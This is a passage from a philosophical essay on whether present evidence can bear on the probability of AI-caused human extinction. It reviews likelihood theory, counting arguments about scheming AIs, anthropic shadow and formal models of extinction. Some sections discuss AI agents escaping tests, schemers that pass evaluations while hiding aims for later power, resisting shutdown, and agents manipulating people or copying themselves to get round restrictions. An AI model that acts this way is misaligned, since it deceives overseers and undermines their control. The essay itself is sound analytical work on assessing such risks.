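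Norton (2011), in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, objects more generally that when Bayesians explain why an observation is good evidence, they rely mostly on a high likelihood ratio. That ratio is an assumption they bring in from outside the probability calculus. The calculus is useful for making sure that people combine such assumptions consistently, but Nina and Paul both do that already.

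### When every set of weights gives the same direction

Sometimes people with different weights must still agree on which hypothesis the evidence favours, a condition called *directional agreement*. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* contains a theorem for the case where everyone accepts the same likelihood for each specific version but may choose any prior probabilities. They all agree that e favours h over r if and only if every version of h has a higher likelihood than every version of r.

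The proof is short. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest item or higher than its highest, so if the condition holds, P(e given h) exceeds P(e given r) whatever the weights. If the condition fails, some version of h gives e no higher a probability than some version of r does. Someone who puts all her weight on those two versions will not find that e favours h. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism*, prove a slightly weaker form, which allows ties and guarantees only that nobody's odds move away from h. (A related result covers people who rank likelihoods without putting numbers on them.)

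In the escape example, the lowest likelihood under extinction is 0.1 and the highest under survival is 0.5, so the condition fails. It also fails in the other direction, because the lowest likelihood under survival is 0.1 and the highest under extinction is 0.6. The theorem therefore allows Nina and Paul to disagree. Depending on the weights, the ratio can range from 0.2 (0.1/0.5) to 6 (0.6/0.1).

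A more specific hypothesis about the coin is enough to restore agreement. If the hypothesis is that the bias lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the likelihood of eight heads is at least 0.19, compared with 0.044 for a fair coin, so everyone must agree that the tosses favour bias. If the hypothesis is only that the bias is above 0.5, people can disagree about what the tosses favour. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf give the example of someone who is practically certain that a coin lands heads almost every time. When she sees eight heads in ten tosses, her probability that the coin does *not* favour heads roughly doubles, from about 6 to 11 in a hundred million billion, because two tails are more likely from a coin with a bias near 0.5 than from one that almost always lands heads.

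The theorem is demanding because it allows any prior, including silly ones. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf also consider limiting the permissible priors, which makes agreement easier to reach. The limits might come from background science or from rules such as a court's presumption of innocence. In the escape example, it would be enough for Nina and Paul to agree that open defiance has at least half the weight under extinction and that contained defiance has at most half the weight under survival. Then P(e given h) would be at least 0.35 and P(e given r) at most 0.30. They could then argue about these two fairly specific claims instead of whether the escape is evidence for extinction, though someone would still have to find reasons for the claims.

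Some philosophers and statisticians have proposed avoiding weights by letting the best-fitting version stand for the whole hypothesis. In the example, this means comparing 0.6 with 0.5, which gives everyone the same ratio of 1.2 in favour of extinction. The rule agrees with the theorem whenever the theorem's condition holds, and for simple hypotheses it reduces to the ordinary law of likelihood. However, *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* objects that under this rule evidence can "favour" a hypothesis even though it should make some rational people less confident in it. Paul is one such person, because the evidence should cut his odds on extinction by almost half.

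The rule also favors vague hypotheses, because adding a version to a hypothesis can never lower its best fit. "The coin is not fair" has a version in which a hidden mechanism forces the observed result, so its likelihood under the rule is always 1. "AI will cause human extinction" likewise has a version in which this escape is the first step. Such versions have almost no effect on a weighted average, because hardly anyone would have given them any weight in advance. Statisticians do use the ratio of best fits in tests, but they then calculate how often chance alone would produce a ratio that large.

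### A designer with unknown aims

Nina and Paul at least knew how probable the escape was under each version. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that under some hypotheses, we can't know how probable the evidence is. He criticizes the argument that an intelligent designer must have made organisms, because parts such as the vertebrate eye work too well to have arisen without one.

Defenders of this argument often stress how improbable the eye would be without a designer. Sober replies in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that this low probability is not enough to reject the hypothesis that there was no designer. An observation refutes a theory that rules it out, but a theory may still be probable even if it makes the observation very improbable. As with the coins, we have to compare the two hypotheses, so we also need the probability of the eye if there *was* a designer.

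The hypothesis that a designer made the eye has no likelihood of its own. A designer who wanted animals to see well and could make transparent tissue would probably have produced something like an eye, but one who preferred blind animals or couldn't make a lens would not. Assuming that the designer wanted exactly the eye we observe doesn't help, because that infers the aim from the evidence, and the same method would give any hypothesis a likelihood of 1. Sober therefore requires independent knowledge of the designer's aims and abilities. We have such knowledge about watchmakers, which is why a watch is good evidence of a watchmaker.

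In the formula, each possible combination of a designer's aims and powers is a specific version of the hypothesis. Sober argues that we have no basis for assigning the weights when the designer is unknown.

A misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people with goals that conflict with theirs, is similar in some respects. The extinction hypothesis does imply that it could kill everyone and that its aims are compatible with doing so, but this leaves a vast range of possible aims. The evidence also comes from a different system. Even if we knew exactly what a future AI would want, we would need a further assumption to predict how a much weaker agent behaves in a test today. It is also just as easy to infer the aims from the evidence, by reasoning that the agent broke out and that breaking out is what a misaligned AI would do.

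The comparison fails in one important respect. Engineers can train small AI agents, change the training, measure what the agents can do, and check whether their aims change too, but nobody can run such experiments on a designer of organisms. We can therefore gain independent, though incomplete, knowledge of the aims and powers of AI systems that resemble today's. We might not even need to know the aims exactly. Many AI researchers argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, an idea called instrumental convergence. If that is true of a certain kind of agent, it makes some behaviour probable whatever the agent's final goal. But it is an auxiliary assumption that needs its own evidence, and it doesn't settle whether such an agent would act early or wait. Sober's objection therefore seems strongest against claims about a superintelligence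 unlike anything built so far, and weaker against claims about the next few generations of AI agents.

In *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022), Boudry and Leuridan reject his requirement as too strict, because it would also forbid everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. They think the design argument fails because it conflicts with the empirical evidence, not because it can't be tested.

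They seem right that the requirement is too strict as a general rule. If astronauts found an engine on Mars, they would infer that somebody had made it, even if they knew nothing about the maker's aims. They could do so because the probability that geological processes would produce an engine is practically zero. Even if only one possible maker in a million would want to build an engine there, the likelihood ratio is enormous. So we can sometimes do without a number for P(e given h), as long as we are confident that it is far above P(e given r). This doesn't help much with the escaping agent, because agents may well break out of tests in futures where humanity survives. If P(e given r) is 0.1 or 0.5, we can't tell which hypothesis the escape supports by knowing only that P(e given h) is "not too tiny".

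Salmon allows people to add whatever assumption they like, but makes them pay for it. He calls such an assumption a *plausible scenario*, a story about how the evidence could have come about if the theory is true. If T₁ and T₂ are the theories and A₁ and A₂ the scenarios added to them, then

P(A₁ and T₁ given e) / P(A₂ and T₂ given e) = [P(e given A₁ and T₁) / P(e given A₂ and T₂)] × [P(A₁ and T₁) / P(A₂ and T₂)]

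A scenario that makes the evidence certain raises the likelihood to 1. But P(A₁ and T₁) can't be higher than P(T₁), and it is much lower if the scenario is far-fetched. This seems the best of the three positions, because it explains what is wrong with inferring aims from the evidence without forbidding all guesses about aims. It also shows that the argument now depends on how plausible the scenario is.

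People are not always good at judging that. In the nineteenth century, supporters of the wave theory of light explained how a wave could travel through empty space by assuming that a substance called the ether filled it. The ether had to be dense enough to carry the waves and thin enough for planets to pass through it without noticeably slowing down. Many physicists accepted this assumption, which was wrong. Earlier, astronomers had found it hard to believe the correct assumption that some stars are extremely far away.

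### Explanations nobody has thought of

Even if Nina and Paul made a much longer list of versions, it would be incomplete. George Barnard raised this problem with the Bayesian Leonard Savage at a statistics forum. He argued that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to 1 only if we include every hypothesis that might explain the data, and he thought we could never list them all. A blog republished these 1962 remarks as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015).

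Bayesians deal with this by adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, "none of the stated hypotheses is true". A doctor might consider five diseases and leave some probability for "something else". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* explains that when researchers discover a new disease, it becomes a separate hypothesis, and the catch-all then covers only the remaining possibilities.

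Salmon reports the philosopher Abner Shimony's view that the catch-all deserves a fairly high prior probability. Science is difficult, and scientists have repeatedly ended up accepting a theory that nobody had conceived when they were choosing between its predecessors. This argument from experience might give us a rough number for the prior.

The catch-all's likelihood is much harder to estimate. To calculate how probable any single hypothesis is given the evidence, we need P(e given catch-all), which Salmon calls "totally intractable". The catch-all includes theories that nobody will think of for centuries. Some of them would make the evidence certain, but we can't infer the average over all of them from that. To estimate that average, we would have to guess the future course of science.

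Salmon gives an example from optics. In 1831 David Brewster argued that the wave theory of light could not explain the dark lines he found in sunlight that had passed through certain gases. The gas blocked one precise colour but let through the colours closest to it. The particle theory, which Brewster preferred, couldn't explain the lines either. Salmon remarks that with hindsight the catch-all was looking very strong. The lines turned out to depend on the structure of atoms, and the theory that explains them helped to overthrow the physics both sides relied on. A careful physicist in 1831 could have worked out how badly each theory explained the lines, but had no way to calculate how well an unknown theory would explain them.

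Salmon proposes comparing only theories that somebody has stated, instead of asking how probable a single theory is. The odds form of Bayes' theorem makes this comparison without the catch-all, because P(e) cancels. The drawback is that both theories could still be false.

For scientific theories this is often acceptable. It is a bigger problem for "AI will cause human extinction", because the rival hypothesis, "AI will not cause human extinction", is its negation and so covers every other future, including those nobody has imagined. The extinction hypothesis has unimagined versions too. Suppose Nina reserves 30% of the weight under each hypothesis for versions she hasn't thought of, and scales her other weights down to match. The likelihoods of the unknown versions could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(e given h) lies between 0.33 and 0.63, and P(e given r) lies between 0.13 and 0.43. The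 ratio could then be anywhere from 0.77 to 5, so Nina alone can no longer tell which hypothesis the escape supports.

Nina could follow Salmon's advice and compare two stated versions, such as open defiance and contained defiance. The ratio is then 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and it doesn't depend on weights or unknown versions. This result is clear but rather weak. It concerns two particular stories about agents that ignore their limits, and she can't turn it into a ratio for extinction without bringing back the weights and unknown versions.

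### Counting possibilities

Perhaps the weights need not depend on anyone's judgment. Under the *principle of indifference*, we give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. If we could list the ways an AI might turn out, we could find the weight of a version by counting.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) discusses an argument of this kind about schemers, meaning AIs that behave well in training because they want power later. An AI that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, close to what its trainers reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training helps with all of them. Many more possible schemers than non-schemers therefore do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

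Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" form of the argument: there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He also warns that counting arguments can go wrong by neglecting selection, since training that actively works against schemers might quickly outweigh their greater number.

In the escape example, the counting argument would give scheming more weight. Schemers rarely break out of tests, so P(e given h) would fall. Someone persuaded by the argument should therefore worry more about extinction in general, but treat an open escape as weaker evidence for it.

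Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They show that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary neural networks. A network that overfits has memorised its training examples and fails on new ones. To succeed on new examples, a network must compute something fairly specific, whereas an overfitting network can do anything outside its training set. There are therefore many more ways to overfit, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

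One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. Almost all of the assignments that get all 992 examples right are still useless for addition. If these remaining assignments were equally probable, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a new sum right, but real networks do learn to add.

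Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some of these bad networks by rewarding a network for failing on examples outside its training set. The resulting networks did nearly perfectly on the training examples and little better than chance on new ones. Many of them had settings close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right, so normal training reaches good networks even when bad ones are close by.

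The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had faced the same problem much earlier. Norton illustrates it with objects that may or may not have a property. With three objects, there are eight possible combinations. If all eight are equally probable and we learn that the first two objects have the property, two combinations remain, and the third object still has a 50% chance of having it, so we have learned nothing from experience. Carnap wanted examples to count as evidence, so he gave more probability to combinations in which the objects are alike. That choice was sensible, but it doesn't follow from counting the combinations.

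The principle of indifference also contradicts itself, because it gives different probabilities depending on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong (2026), illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random line" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it, and neither does "a random AI" until someone specifies a training process.

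### Replies to the critique

Some defenders of counting reply that nobody should have known in advance that networks would generalise. Before the rise of deep learning, many researchers expected large networks to overfit, and it was reasonable to take that possibility seriously. If we know as little about scheming as they knew about overfitting, we should take scheming seriously too. This is a fair defence of the hazy argument, but it supports only a vague conclusion. "Substantial weight" could mean 0.1 or 0.5, and that difference matters a lot for the likelihood.

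Evan Hubinger and others gave a more technical reply in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. They count settings of a network, or programs, instead of patterns of behaviour. Suppose a program has n bits and only k of them are needed to specify some behaviour. The other n − k bits can take any values, so 2^(n−k) programs behave this way. A behaviour that needs ten fewer bits has 1,024 times as many programs, so simple behaviour is much more common among programs. The rule for addition is far simpler than a list of arbitrary answers, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

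That seems to answer the parody, but it changes the argument, which now depends on whether a schemer is simpler than an honest AI in the sense relevant to training. One commenter argues that it is, because "helpfulness" takes many bits to specify while a schemer can have whatever goal happens to be there. Belrose and Pope think "simple" is too ambiguous here to rely on intuition. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. Another commenter asks what counting the possibilities still contributes once they have unequal weights, and the answer is probably very little.

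The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only at the deepest level of explanation. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we could then count goals even though we can't count behaviours, and the comparison with overfitting would no longer hold. Belrose and Pope answer that an AI's "goal" is only a convenient description of its behaviour, so goals are not the deeper level. This part of their essay drew a lot of criticism. Belrose replied that it was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of the principle, and that the counting argument fails without the principle.

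A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that almost any way of dividing up the possible goals gives friendly ones a tiny share, unless someone builds in very specific information. The post's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author replies that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily because it selects for them. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the more the counting method differs from how developers actually train AI.

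The counting argument is a good reason not to assume that an AI will have friendly goals by default. But we can't get a weight from it, because the answer depends on what we count and on what training selects for. We can't get one from Belrose and Pope's critique of the argument either. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, but refuting the counting argument doesn't show that the probability is low. To show that, they need their claims about what networks tend to learn, which they give only briefly. Carlsmith says that if there is active evidence that training disfavours schemers, it is worth arguing for that directly.

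Experiments can provide evidence of this kind. In work that a commenter on the essay cites, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When they moved the coin to random places in a few percent of the training levels, it learned to go for the coin. So training can produce the wrong goal, and a small change to the training data can correct it, even though astronomically many other goals would have fitted the corrected data equally well. But the game-playing AI did not know it was being trained, whereas a schemer would know and would go for the coin during training whatever its actual goal.

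## When present evidence fits both futures equally well

Suppose two AIs have passed every test their developers gave them. One is honest, and the other is a schemer that behaves well because it wants power later. If the schemer never slips up, good results were certain under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the developers can't use the tests to tell the two apart.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on LessWrong in February 2026, extends this worry to the whole record of AI so far. It calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same number on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical, because new sightings soon correct a bad estimate. The author argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, and that more evidence of the kind we already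 have won't change that.

### From equal predictions to stubborn priors

The essay's two frameworks come from a recent quarrel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about misaligned AI, replied with a mocking parable in which AI is an incoming asteroid and a cult reasons as Bostrom does. The author uses the two men only as stand-ins for the frameworks, and notes that Bostrom's paper considers probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% without defending any one of them.

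The argument runs as follows:

1. A framework makes some futures simple to describe and others complicated. In one, "a misaligned AI kills everyone" is the simple default. In the other, the simple default is a future in which institutions keep AI under control.
2. Simpler futures get higher prior probabilities, so the frameworks start with very different priors for catastrophe.
3. Both frameworks predict the record so far equally well.
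4. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore close to 1, and the posterior odds stay close to the prior odds.

If this is right, someone who says that the probability of doom is 15% is mostly reporting which framework they use.

A theorem in the essay shows that averaging over many models, including moderate ones, cannot be relied on to keep the total stable. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one group of models puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and another puts it at 5%. If one framework gives the first group twice the weight of the second, and another framework does the reverse, their averages are 62% and 33%. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1 instead, the averages are about 90% and 5%, almost as far apart as the groups themselves. Such lopsided weights are easy to get in the theory the essay uses, where each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its prior, so a difference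 of ten bits is enough.

The author denies that this makes every conclusion equally acceptable, because the length of the programs needed to translate one framework into the other limits how far the two can disagree. That is true, but the limit is loose. Twenty bits of translation already allow the odds to differ by a factor of a million, and a real translation between two worldviews would surely be longer.

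### Partial identification

Data *partially identify* a quantity, in the economist Charles Manski's terminology, when they can only narrow it to a range. Suppose pollsters put a yes-or-no question to 1,000 people, 800 answer, and half of those say yes. The pollsters know nothing about the other 200. If all of them would have said no, the share of yes is 40%, and if all would have said yes, it is 60%. Asking a million people makes both bounds more exact, but if a fifth of them still refuse to answer, the gap between the bounds remains. A pollster who reports 50% has added an assumption, perhaps that the people who refused are like the people who answered.

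According to the essay, the record of AI partially identifies the probability of catastrophe in the same way, except that the range of possible values is enormous. Any single number within that range depends on an assumption that we can't check against the record.

### One observation, two directions

Suppose a company releases a model that finds many zero-days, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. In the framework that predicts misaligned AI, this is bad news because it means that capabilities are advancing faster than control. In the other framework, the release lowers the risk because it alerts governments in time for them to act.

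The author treats the gap between the two frameworks as a random walk, in which some observations widen it and others narrow it. If more than half widen it, the two sides will probably never agree. If fewer than half do, they will eventually agree, but it can take a very long time. When the gap starts at 20 equal steps, agreement takes 100 observations on average if 40% of them widen the gap, and 1,000 if 49% do. To address this, the author proposes that the two sides settle in advance what a given observation would mean.

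Evidence can be neutral between two people's frameworks and still change both their estimates. Suppose two people each start with a 50% probability of catastrophe. One gives the zero-days a probability of 0.4 if catastrophe is coming and 0.2 if it isn't, and the other reverses these probabilities. The discovery raises the first person's estimate to 67% and lowers the second's to 33%. But both gave the discovery an overall probability of 0.3, so it doesn't favour either framework.

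That balance is a coincidence of the numbers, however. Nina and Paul disagreed about whether an AI agent's escape from a test was evidence for extinction. With a 10% prior for extinction, the escape had a probability of 0.21 on Nina's figures and 0.40 on Paul's. It therefore favours Paul's assumptions over Nina's by 1.9 to 1, and anyone who takes both sets seriously should give Paul's more weight than before. People who interpret an observation in opposite ways will often also have given it different probabilities beforehand. The random walk leaves out the evidence this provides about whose assumptions are better.

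### The planet that no meteor has hit

In the comments on the essay, one reader describes a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading for them. They know enough physics and geology to predict what will happen, so the reader concludes that a lack of precedents can't be what makes a probability unknowable. The author agrees, but says the inhabitants have learned how the mechanism works by watching other things, whereas people disagree about the mechanism in the case of AI.

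The commenter also thinks that we already have plenty of evidence about AI. People who argue for doom appeal to models of algorithms, economics and politics, and their opponents attack those models with further facts about the world. An ideal reasoner with endless patience could surely settle the question from what we know today, if necessary by simulating a million civilisations that build superintelligence. The author replies that the evidence has to discriminate between the hypotheses, however much of it there is. If "doom through deceptive AI" and "safety through stable institutions" both perfectly predict today's algorithms and politics, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1. More computing power doesn't help either, because a reasoner who doesn't know which laws govern the world doesn't know which civilisations to simulate.

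The whole dispute depends on the premise that the rival frameworks predict the record equally well. The author concedes that frameworks differ in accuracy on some points, but argues that good models are modular, so if part of one framework predicts the present well, proponents of the other can adopt that part and still predict a different future.

We can always find two accounts that fit the past equally well and disagree about the future. For example, "The asteroid obeys Newton's laws until Tuesday and then swerves" predicts every sighting up to Monday as well as Newton's laws do, so no number of sightings before Tuesday will move the likelihood ratio away from 1. Astronomers ignore this hypothesis because its prior probability is negligible, and they all agree on that. People disagree about which AI futures are far-fetched because they share less theory about AI than astronomers share about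 asteroids, but research can reduce that difference. If a framework gave the record a low probability in advance, its supporters can adopt a rival's explanation afterwards, but the record still counts against the original version.

The premise therefore seems plausible for some pairs of accounts and false for others, so it needs checking for each piece of evidence. The author goes much too far in saying that even a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors. That is true only for accounts that always place the catastrophe in the future. If AI had a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 0.004%, so survival would favour perfectly safe AI by some 23,000 to 1. The author is nearly right about short periods. If the chance of extinction within a decade is 10%, surviving the decade favours safety by a factor of only about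 1.1 (1/0.9).

### Does survival count as evidence?

This calculation treats survival as ordinary evidence, although nobody can observe their own extinction. That was the objection to the RHIC safety case. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoids this problem by using the Earth's late formation instead of its survival. If planet-destroying events were common, few late-forming planets would get the chance to produce observers, and most observers would live on planets older than ours. It concludes that natural events of this kind happen at most once in a billion years.

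Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, applied the idea to natural hazards more widely. The shadow is the set of histories that nobody could have lived to record. Let P be the probability of a supervolcanic eruption in a given million years and Q the probability that humanity survives one. Among histories with survivors, the probability that an eruption occurred is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

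With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1 this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate from the survivors' record. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that if an event would certainly wipe us out, we should have no confidence in estimates of its probability based on the historical record.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this calculation answers the wrong question. It gives the record that survivors should expect to see if the true rate is known, but we already know the record and want to infer the rate.

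To see the difference, take eleven periods with one eruption and no extinction, and compare an eruption rate of 1/2 with a rate of 1/11. For a rate p,

P(record given p) = 11 × p × (1 − p)^10 × 0.1

The 0.1 chance of surviving the one eruption that happened is the same for both rates, so it cancels, and the record favours the lower rate by 72 to 1. We can split this ratio into two parts. The probability of surviving all eleven periods is 0.39 at the lower rate and 0.0014 at the higher one, so survival alone favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1. Given survival, one eruption in eleven periods favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1, which is the only part the shadow argument includes. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives the overall ratio of 72.

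Thomas also has an answer for events that nobody would survive. The usual analogy is a woman who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes, so she catches only big fish and learns nothing about the small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Our existence is evidence in the same way, because the chance that anyone is here to check the record depends on how common the disasters are.

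A Martian who would be safe whatever happened on Earth could have found a dead planet here, so for her the survival of life on Earth is clearly evidence that disasters are rare. A human can know everything she knows about volcanoes and history. His only extra information is that he is the human, and it is hard to see how that could bear on the rate of eruptions.

The original argument is still partly right. If we simulated the Earth many times and asked only the survivors, their estimates of the risk would be too low on average. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post from 2022, accepts that the same is true of observers who still have a blue sky after a million years, but points out that the colour of the sky adds nothing to what they know from the historical record. Frequentists and Bayesians disagree here much as they did over the law of likelihood.

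Thomas expects people to resist his assumption that the number of observers makes no difference. Under some theories, we should reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that one such theory, the self-sampling assumption, doesn't support the shadow either. In its Cold War example, the chance of nuclear extinction was either 99% or 10%, so survival favours the lower figure by 90 to 1. An anthropic shadow can still arise if there are very many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers on the ones that survived, because some such observers will exist however high the risk is. But choosing that group requires a further argument, and Thomas seems to have the better case. If he is right, the Earth's survival was better evidence about the safety of particle colliders than Tegmark and Bostrom allowed.

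This matters less for AI than one might expect. Survival is weak evidence about AI mainly because the relevant record is so short. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, and Thomas cites a calculation that surviving this long supports a natural extinction rate of one in 100 million a year a million times more strongly than a rate of seven in 100,000. But advanced AI existed in none of those years. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that we can generally learn little about man-made hazards from deep history.

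### What a model would have to contain

Where there is no long record, a theoretical model might help. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what such a model would need before we could learn anything about extinction from it.

In their first example, Alice has built a rocket and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved before the rocket gets there. A model that predicted the flight accurately might need mathematics that nobody has invented yet. Alice and Bob can check Bob's argument with a simpler model, as long as it includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test his argument. A model with all three features could still fail, for instance because it leaves out the Moon's width.

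The claim they examine is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They call it a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and they take no position on whether it is true. Each step of the argument for it requires something of the model:

| Step in the argument | What the model needs | Example that lacks it |
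|---|---|---|
| We can't specify our values perfectly | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that are not basic building blocks | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An agent with a badly specified goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that the agent can modify or take apart almost anywhere | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that stand for human extinction | A boat-racing game in which a boat can crash |
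| A powerful agent will get round restrictions | Other agents to manipulate, a way to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the surroundings, or effects its designers didn't foresee (one is enough) | A model of the Earth built inside Minecraft |

Someone must also have at least tried to make the model resemble its subject. The rules of chess, for example, are a good model of chess but a poor model of a medieval war. A rigorous proof also requires experts to be able to work out the agent's near-optimal strategy and show that it is near-optimal, as they can for some variants of poker.

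This last requirement conflicts with the others. If the agent can dismantle anything, the model has to specify what everything is made of, and if the agent can manipulate people, the model has to include people who react flexibly. Every such addition makes the best strategy harder to find. The real world has everything in the table, but nobody can find the best strategy in it. Kovarik and colleagues tentatively conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not the danger is real.

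The word "might" is necessary because they infer from how the conditions look that a suitable model would be too complex, and don't prove that no simple model could meet them. They also think it may be possible to split the question into parts that manageable models can handle. A model that nobody can solve may still be worth running on a computer, as epidemiologists do with models of outbreaks. But the claim is about an agent with unlimited power to pursue its goal, so even a proof of it wouldn't give a likelihood such as the probability that a much weaker agent escapes from a test this year.

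When theory can't settle a question, scientists normally run an experiment. Here the direct experiment would be to let an extremely powerful AI pursue some goal without limit and see whether humanity goes extinct. Kovarik and colleagues point out that nobody should run it unless they are already confident that the hypothesis is false. Less direct experiments usually involve building powerful AI too, which adds to the risk if there is one. Training small agents in video games is safe enough, but it only tests single steps of the argument.

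### Defining "permanent loss"

Extinction is a fairly clear event, but many people who worry about AI have a broader one in mind, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The AI Impacts survey also asked about more than extinction. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that nobody can define such an event well enough to compute its probability.

Under the definition, there is a time after which humanity never recovers. We can't confirm this by waiting, as we can confirm that a computer program stops, because a civilisation that has lain in ruins for a million years might recover the year after. Anyone who estimates the probability by simulating many futures and counting the bad ones needs a rule that labels each future as a loss or not after a finite time. Two futures can be identical up to that time and differ afterwards, so any such rule will mislabel some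 of them. The author also argues that each halving of the error requires another bit of information in the rule, which neither computation nor data can provide. The choice is therefore between a simple rule that miscounts many futures and a complicated one that depends heavily on its maker's assumptions.

An event involving "never" can still have a definite probability, even though the point about rules for sorting futures is sound. A gambler betting on the coin that lands heads 80% of the time starts with one pound, wins a pound on each head and loses one on each tail. The probability that he never goes broke is exactly 75%, although no finite number of tosses could confirm that he never will. We know this because we have a model of the coin. Lacking such a model of humanity's future is a bigger obstacle than the infinite time. We can also replace "never" with "not within 10,000 years",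 though we will then count some very slow recoveries as losses.

The word "potential" is harder to replace. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether a definition should go by how things actually turn out or by the prospects at the time, and whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. Suppose that AI systems take control of every government, and that people win it back three centuries later, though this was very unlikely. The loss was not permanent if we go by the outcome, but if we go by the prospects, the takeover may have been an existential catastrophe on the day it happened, because a good future had become so improbable. Defining catastrophe by prospects lets us judge before we know the outcome, but the definition then depends on a probability, and Greaves also asks what kind of probability it should be. If it is a personal probability, two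 people who watch the same takeover can disagree about whether the catastrophe has already happened.

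## Ranking likelihoods without numbers

Nobody has a model that gives the probability of today's evidence about AI if AI is going to cause human extinction. But people often judge that one thing is more probable than another without knowing either probability. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf give the example of Galileo, who in 1610 saw four objects near Jupiter that moved backwards across the sky when Jupiter did, as it appears to do for a while each time the Earth overtakes it. Galileo took this as evidence that the objects orbit Jupiter, which conflicted with Aristotle's cosmology. Four independent planets could have kept pace with Jupiter by chance, and Galileo had no way to measure how often that would happen. Scientists still agree that the observations were more probable if the objects orbited Jupiter than if they did not.

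This is a *comparative likelihood judgment*, which ranks e as more probable given h than given r without assigning a number to either probability. It can depend on auxiliary assumptions, as a numerical likelihood can. For example, some of Galileo's contemporaries suspected that the telescope produced the objects he saw through it, and anyone who took that suspicion seriously had less reason to accept his comparison.

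Mayo-Wilson and Saraf also imagine a software company that gives job applicants new programming tasks. Because the tasks are new, the interviewers may disagree about how often a qualified applicant finishes a given task, but they can agree that a qualified applicant is more likely to finish it than an unqualified one. If such comparisons were enough to weigh evidence, we could argue about AI without inventing numbers.

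### Rules for a ranking

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that some can't even be compared with each other. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, there may be no answer to whether rain is more probable than not, and we may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. In 1931 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who regarded probability as a person's degree of belief, looked for rules that every sensible ranking of events must obey. In 1940 the mathematician Bernard Koopman gave rules for rankings of the form "A given B is at least as probable as C given D", which is the form we need for comparing likelihoods. Koopman, like Keynes, allowed for probabilities that can't be compared.

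Mayo-Wilson and Saraf take most of their rules from a standard textbook on measurement. In words, the main ones are:

- We can compare any two conditional events, and the comparisons are consistent: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Nothing is more probable than a certainty, and all certainties rank equally.
- If two events exclude each other, we can combine them. When A is at least as probable as A′ and B at least as probable as B′, "A or B" is at least as probable as "A′ or B′".
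- If an outcome takes two steps, we can chain them. When each step is at least as probable as a matching step towards another outcome, the first outcome is at least as probable as the second.

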